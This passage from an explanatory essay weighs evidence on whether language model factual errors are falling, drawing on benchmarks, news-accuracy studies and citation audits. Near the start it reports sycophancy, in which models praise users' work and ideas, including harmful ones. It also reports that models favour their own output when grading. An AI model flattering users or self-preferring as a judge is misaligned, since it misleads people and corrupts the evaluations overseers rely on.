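Queen and Zou describe the reversal curse and the trouble with two-hop questions as structural limits. Newer models have less trouble with both, so even if the limits are structural, they are not fixed. Still, both problems persist, which suggests that errors in recalling and combining facts are harder to eliminate than errors in counting or arithmetic, most of which newer models no longer make.

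Two of the three habits that grew stronger make errors harder to find. If a model praises whatever its user seems to prefer, a writer learns little from its praise of a draft. Gubailovsky recalls that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings. Newer models flatter people more about their work, but they are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when someone challenges it.

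The other habit, in which models favour their own output when judging, affects research because language models grade many of the tests that measure factual errors. A model with this habit may score itself or closely related models too highly. Of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three persisted or grew stronger.

### What a sample of famous findings can show

The 50 findings are not a random sample of language model errors. Queen and Zou chose them from widely cited papers, which probably makes progress look faster than it is, because developers read those papers too and can fix the specific errors they describe. For example, once "How many times does 'r' appear in 'strawberry'?" became a popular test of chatbots, developers had good reason to make sure that their next models answered three. The original prompts and their answers may also have been in a model's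 training text. In either case, performance on the published example can improve more than the general ability it was meant to test.

Papers with striking results also tend to attract attention, and some of those results are partly luck. Repeating such an experiment would produce a smaller effect on average even if models had not changed. Reproduction checks, such as those Queen and Zou carried out, can expose this problem for a particular finding.

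A more basic limitation is that the list contains only failings described by late 2025, so it omits any that first appeared in 2026 models. Even if most of the listed failings have disappeared, that doesn't show that models now have fewer failings overall.

Including small models has the opposite effect. They usually lag behind the best ones, so they make progress at the frontier look slower. Even if the 50 findings were a random sample, the 44% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The study is strong evidence that many famous failings have faded, but much weaker evidence about the share of all errors that have. It also covers bias, flattery and security, so its 44% can't be read as a fall in the factual error rate.

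### A hard test of knowledge

Repeating the same test on new models avoids some of these problems. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and software engineering. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining to answer 0. The overall score runs from −100 to 100.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones when the test appeared in November 2025. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored slightly above zero, where zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The questions are deliberately hard, so these results do not mean that chatbots got about half of people's ordinary questions wrong.

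Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of answers that are wrong. The formula is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 90 right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that gets 5 right and 5 wrong and declines the other 90 has a rate of about 5%, even though half of its answers are wrong. Very small models can therefore do well on this measure. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of any model, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis.

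The table shows the most accurate model at three points in 2026. The spring figures come from an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, and the December figures come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The company lists each model's accuracy and total score. The other columns are calculated from those two numbers, assuming a partly right answer scores zero.

| Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
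|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring | 57% | 37% | 6% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Wrong answers fell by about two thirds in less than a year. The share of questions that the models declined or got partly right hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from answering more questions correctly, not from declining more. The December test was also harder because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that models already mostly got right. This lowered most models' scores, so the table probably understates the improvement.

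Memorising published questions does not explain these gains. Artificial Analysis made a tenth of the original questions public and kept the rest private. In October 2026 it compared 86 models' scores on both sets, and on average they scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a more cautious model, had a hallucination rate of 4% in December, so it was wrong on at most 4% of all the questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. Its caution also led it to give fewer right answers. Fable 5.2, at different settings, had the three highest total scores, the lowest of which was 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon got at most about two thirds of the questions right. Even if it got only half of them right, about 96% of its complete answers would have been correct. A year earlier, the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard was over 25%.

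People who want the most answers would still choose Fable 5.2, while those who cannot check the answers might do better with Gemini 4 Carbon. When Fable 5.2 fails to give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time rather than declining to answer, so even the most knowledgeable model continues to guess.

### Newer models that did worse

Error rates have not fallen with every release. In April 2025, OpenAI published o3 and o4-mini with a technical report, called a system card, that included results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures.

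| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (older) | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 attempted 63% of them and o3 attempted 92%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. So o3 was less reliable than o1 despite giving more right answers, because it guessed much more often.

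The same problem appeared in the FActScore biographies, where o3 got far more claims wrong than the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's next major reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, did better than both. The setback was short, but it shows that better reasoning does not automatically make a model more factually reliable.

OpenAI's more recent figures suggest another large improvement of uncertain size. When the company announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then changed them back. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the original figures and nearly five times Astra's in the temporary ones.

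An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that results on most such tests vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and how the company runs it. That variation matters little when a model's error rate is 50%, but it can be as large as the error rate itself when that rate is 4.2%.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell how closely the test resembles ordinary use. AA-Omniscience is better for comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because one outside organisation asks all their models the same questions.

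### News and legal research

The BBC studied how well chatbots handle the news, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then organised a larger study. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

The share of BBC-assessed answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies, according to the EBU and BBC report. In the second study, about half of Gemini's answers had such problems, compared with about a third of the other assistants' answers. Gemini did much worse in the wider study, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, according to the EBU's (2025) press release. Across all the assistants, 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, including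 invented details and outdated information.

These rates measure the share of answers, not individual claims, that had a significant problem. That problem could be a missing or misleading source as well as a false statement. Jean Philip De Tender of the EBU called the failings "systemic", meaning that they appeared across countries and languages, not that they were unfixable. The BBC's comparison shows that assistants improved within a year.

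Meanwhile, the share of people who use AI chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026 in the Reuters Institute's annual survey, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). If each user asks the same number of questions, that increase produces 43% more answers. Even if the share of faulty answers fell from 51% to 37%, the total number of faulty answers would rise by about 4%. The two changes did not happen over exactly the same period, but the example shows that growing use can cancel an improvement in quality.

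Legal research has followed a similar course. A 2024 Stanford study found that specialised legal tools often hallucinated, although some of their makers had advertised that they did not. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls it foolish to use that study's results against current tools, which are much better. It also dismisses the belief that the tools no longer hallucinate at all. Most companies have stopped claiming this because they know they can't guarantee it.

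### Whether errors only move to harder work

All these comparisons test new models on old questions, but the questions people ask change over time. Someone who trusted a chatbot with a paragraph in 2023 might trust it with a forty-page report in 2026. If people always give a model work at the limit of its ability, they could encounter as many errors as before, even if the model does better on every task they used to give it.

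In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured the length of software tasks that models could complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The tasks a model completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those it completed half the time. Both lengths had been doubling at a similar pace, about every seven months.

Programmers who give a better model longer tasks may not find it more reliable. Suppose a model completes half of all 60-minute tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks. After these task lengths double twice, its successor completes half of all 240-minute tasks and 80% of 48-minute tasks. A programmer who moves up to 48-minute tasks still sees one in five fail. Another who stays with 12-minute tasks sees the failure rate fall from 20% to about 7%, if success varies with task length along the kind of curve METR used.

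Failing a programming task is different from making a false statement, and many factual questions don't get harder from year to year. People who look up a tax allowance or a drug's side effects ask much the same thing every time, so they benefit from a falling error rate. The objection applies more to open-ended work such as research reports, where people can keep asking for more.

In long answers, a lower error rate can make each remaining mistake harder to find. A report with 40 claims and a 2.5% error rate contains one wrong claim on average, and so does a report with 400 claims and a 0.25% error rate. The second report is far more useful, but its reader has to check ten times as many claims to find the mistake.

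A proper test of the objection would give each year's new prompts to the same old model. If its error rate rose, that would mean people were asking harder questions. OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT prompts come close, because two of them included GPT-5 Thinking. The model made major errors in a larger share of answers in the later test, perhaps because the prompts were harder. But its error rate per claim fell, which suggests that OpenAI had also changed its counting method.

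Some errors also remain on easy tasks. The best models still miss some of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, which most people can answer in about a minute. Better models make fewer errors on familiar tasks but still make some, while their users take on longer tasks where new errors can occur.

### Why invented references kept increasing in papers

Newer models rarely invent references, yet Zhao and colleagues found that the share of invented references in scientific papers was still rising in August 2025. Both can be true because that share also depends on how often researchers take references from models.

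Suppose 0.2% of all references in papers come from language models and half of those are invented, so that invented references make up 0.1% of the total. If the share from models grows to 4% and only a tenth of those are invented, invented references make up 0.4% of the total, four times the earlier share, even though each reference from a model is a fifth as likely to be invented.

The dates also matter because the audit ended in 2025, while the newest models Queen and Zou tested came out in September 2026. In 2025, even GPT-5, a leading model, still got many citations wrong without a search tool, although some of these may have cited real papers with wrong details.

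Papers also take time to appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models, and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2024, the median was 504 days for journal articles and 226 for preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. These figures cover the models that researchers tested rather than the ones they used for writing, but a slow journal delays the text along with the results, so references that a 2024 model invented could still reach print in 2026. Delay explains less of the increase on arXiv, where papers appear soon after submission.

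Some researchers may also be using older or cheaper models, which are more likely to invent references, but there is little direct evidence of this. Software companies seem to switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most of the AI traffic measured by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, went to models less than two months old. But Vercel's customers are developers who can change models by editing a line of code, while a scientist with a free account uses whatever model the AI company provides.

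If improvements in models now more than offset the growth in their use, the share of invented references should peak and then fall in papers written from 2026 onwards. Court filings may already show a similar decline, since the number of new cases in Charlotin's database seems to be falling.

Publication delays also distort what people believe about current models. In 2026, 69% of the publications in *When Technology Outruns Science* tested a model that was at least a year old. Turner cites an April 2026 article reporting that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on some kinds of exam question, but the researchers had tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a study of AI therapy that used models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku.

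This delay is in addition to the shelf life that Queen and Zou measured, which they counted from a finding's publication. A typical model in these comparisons was already more than 15 months old by then. Someone who reads such a paper a year later is therefore probably reading about a model more than two years old, and the reported error rate may be several times that of the model they use.
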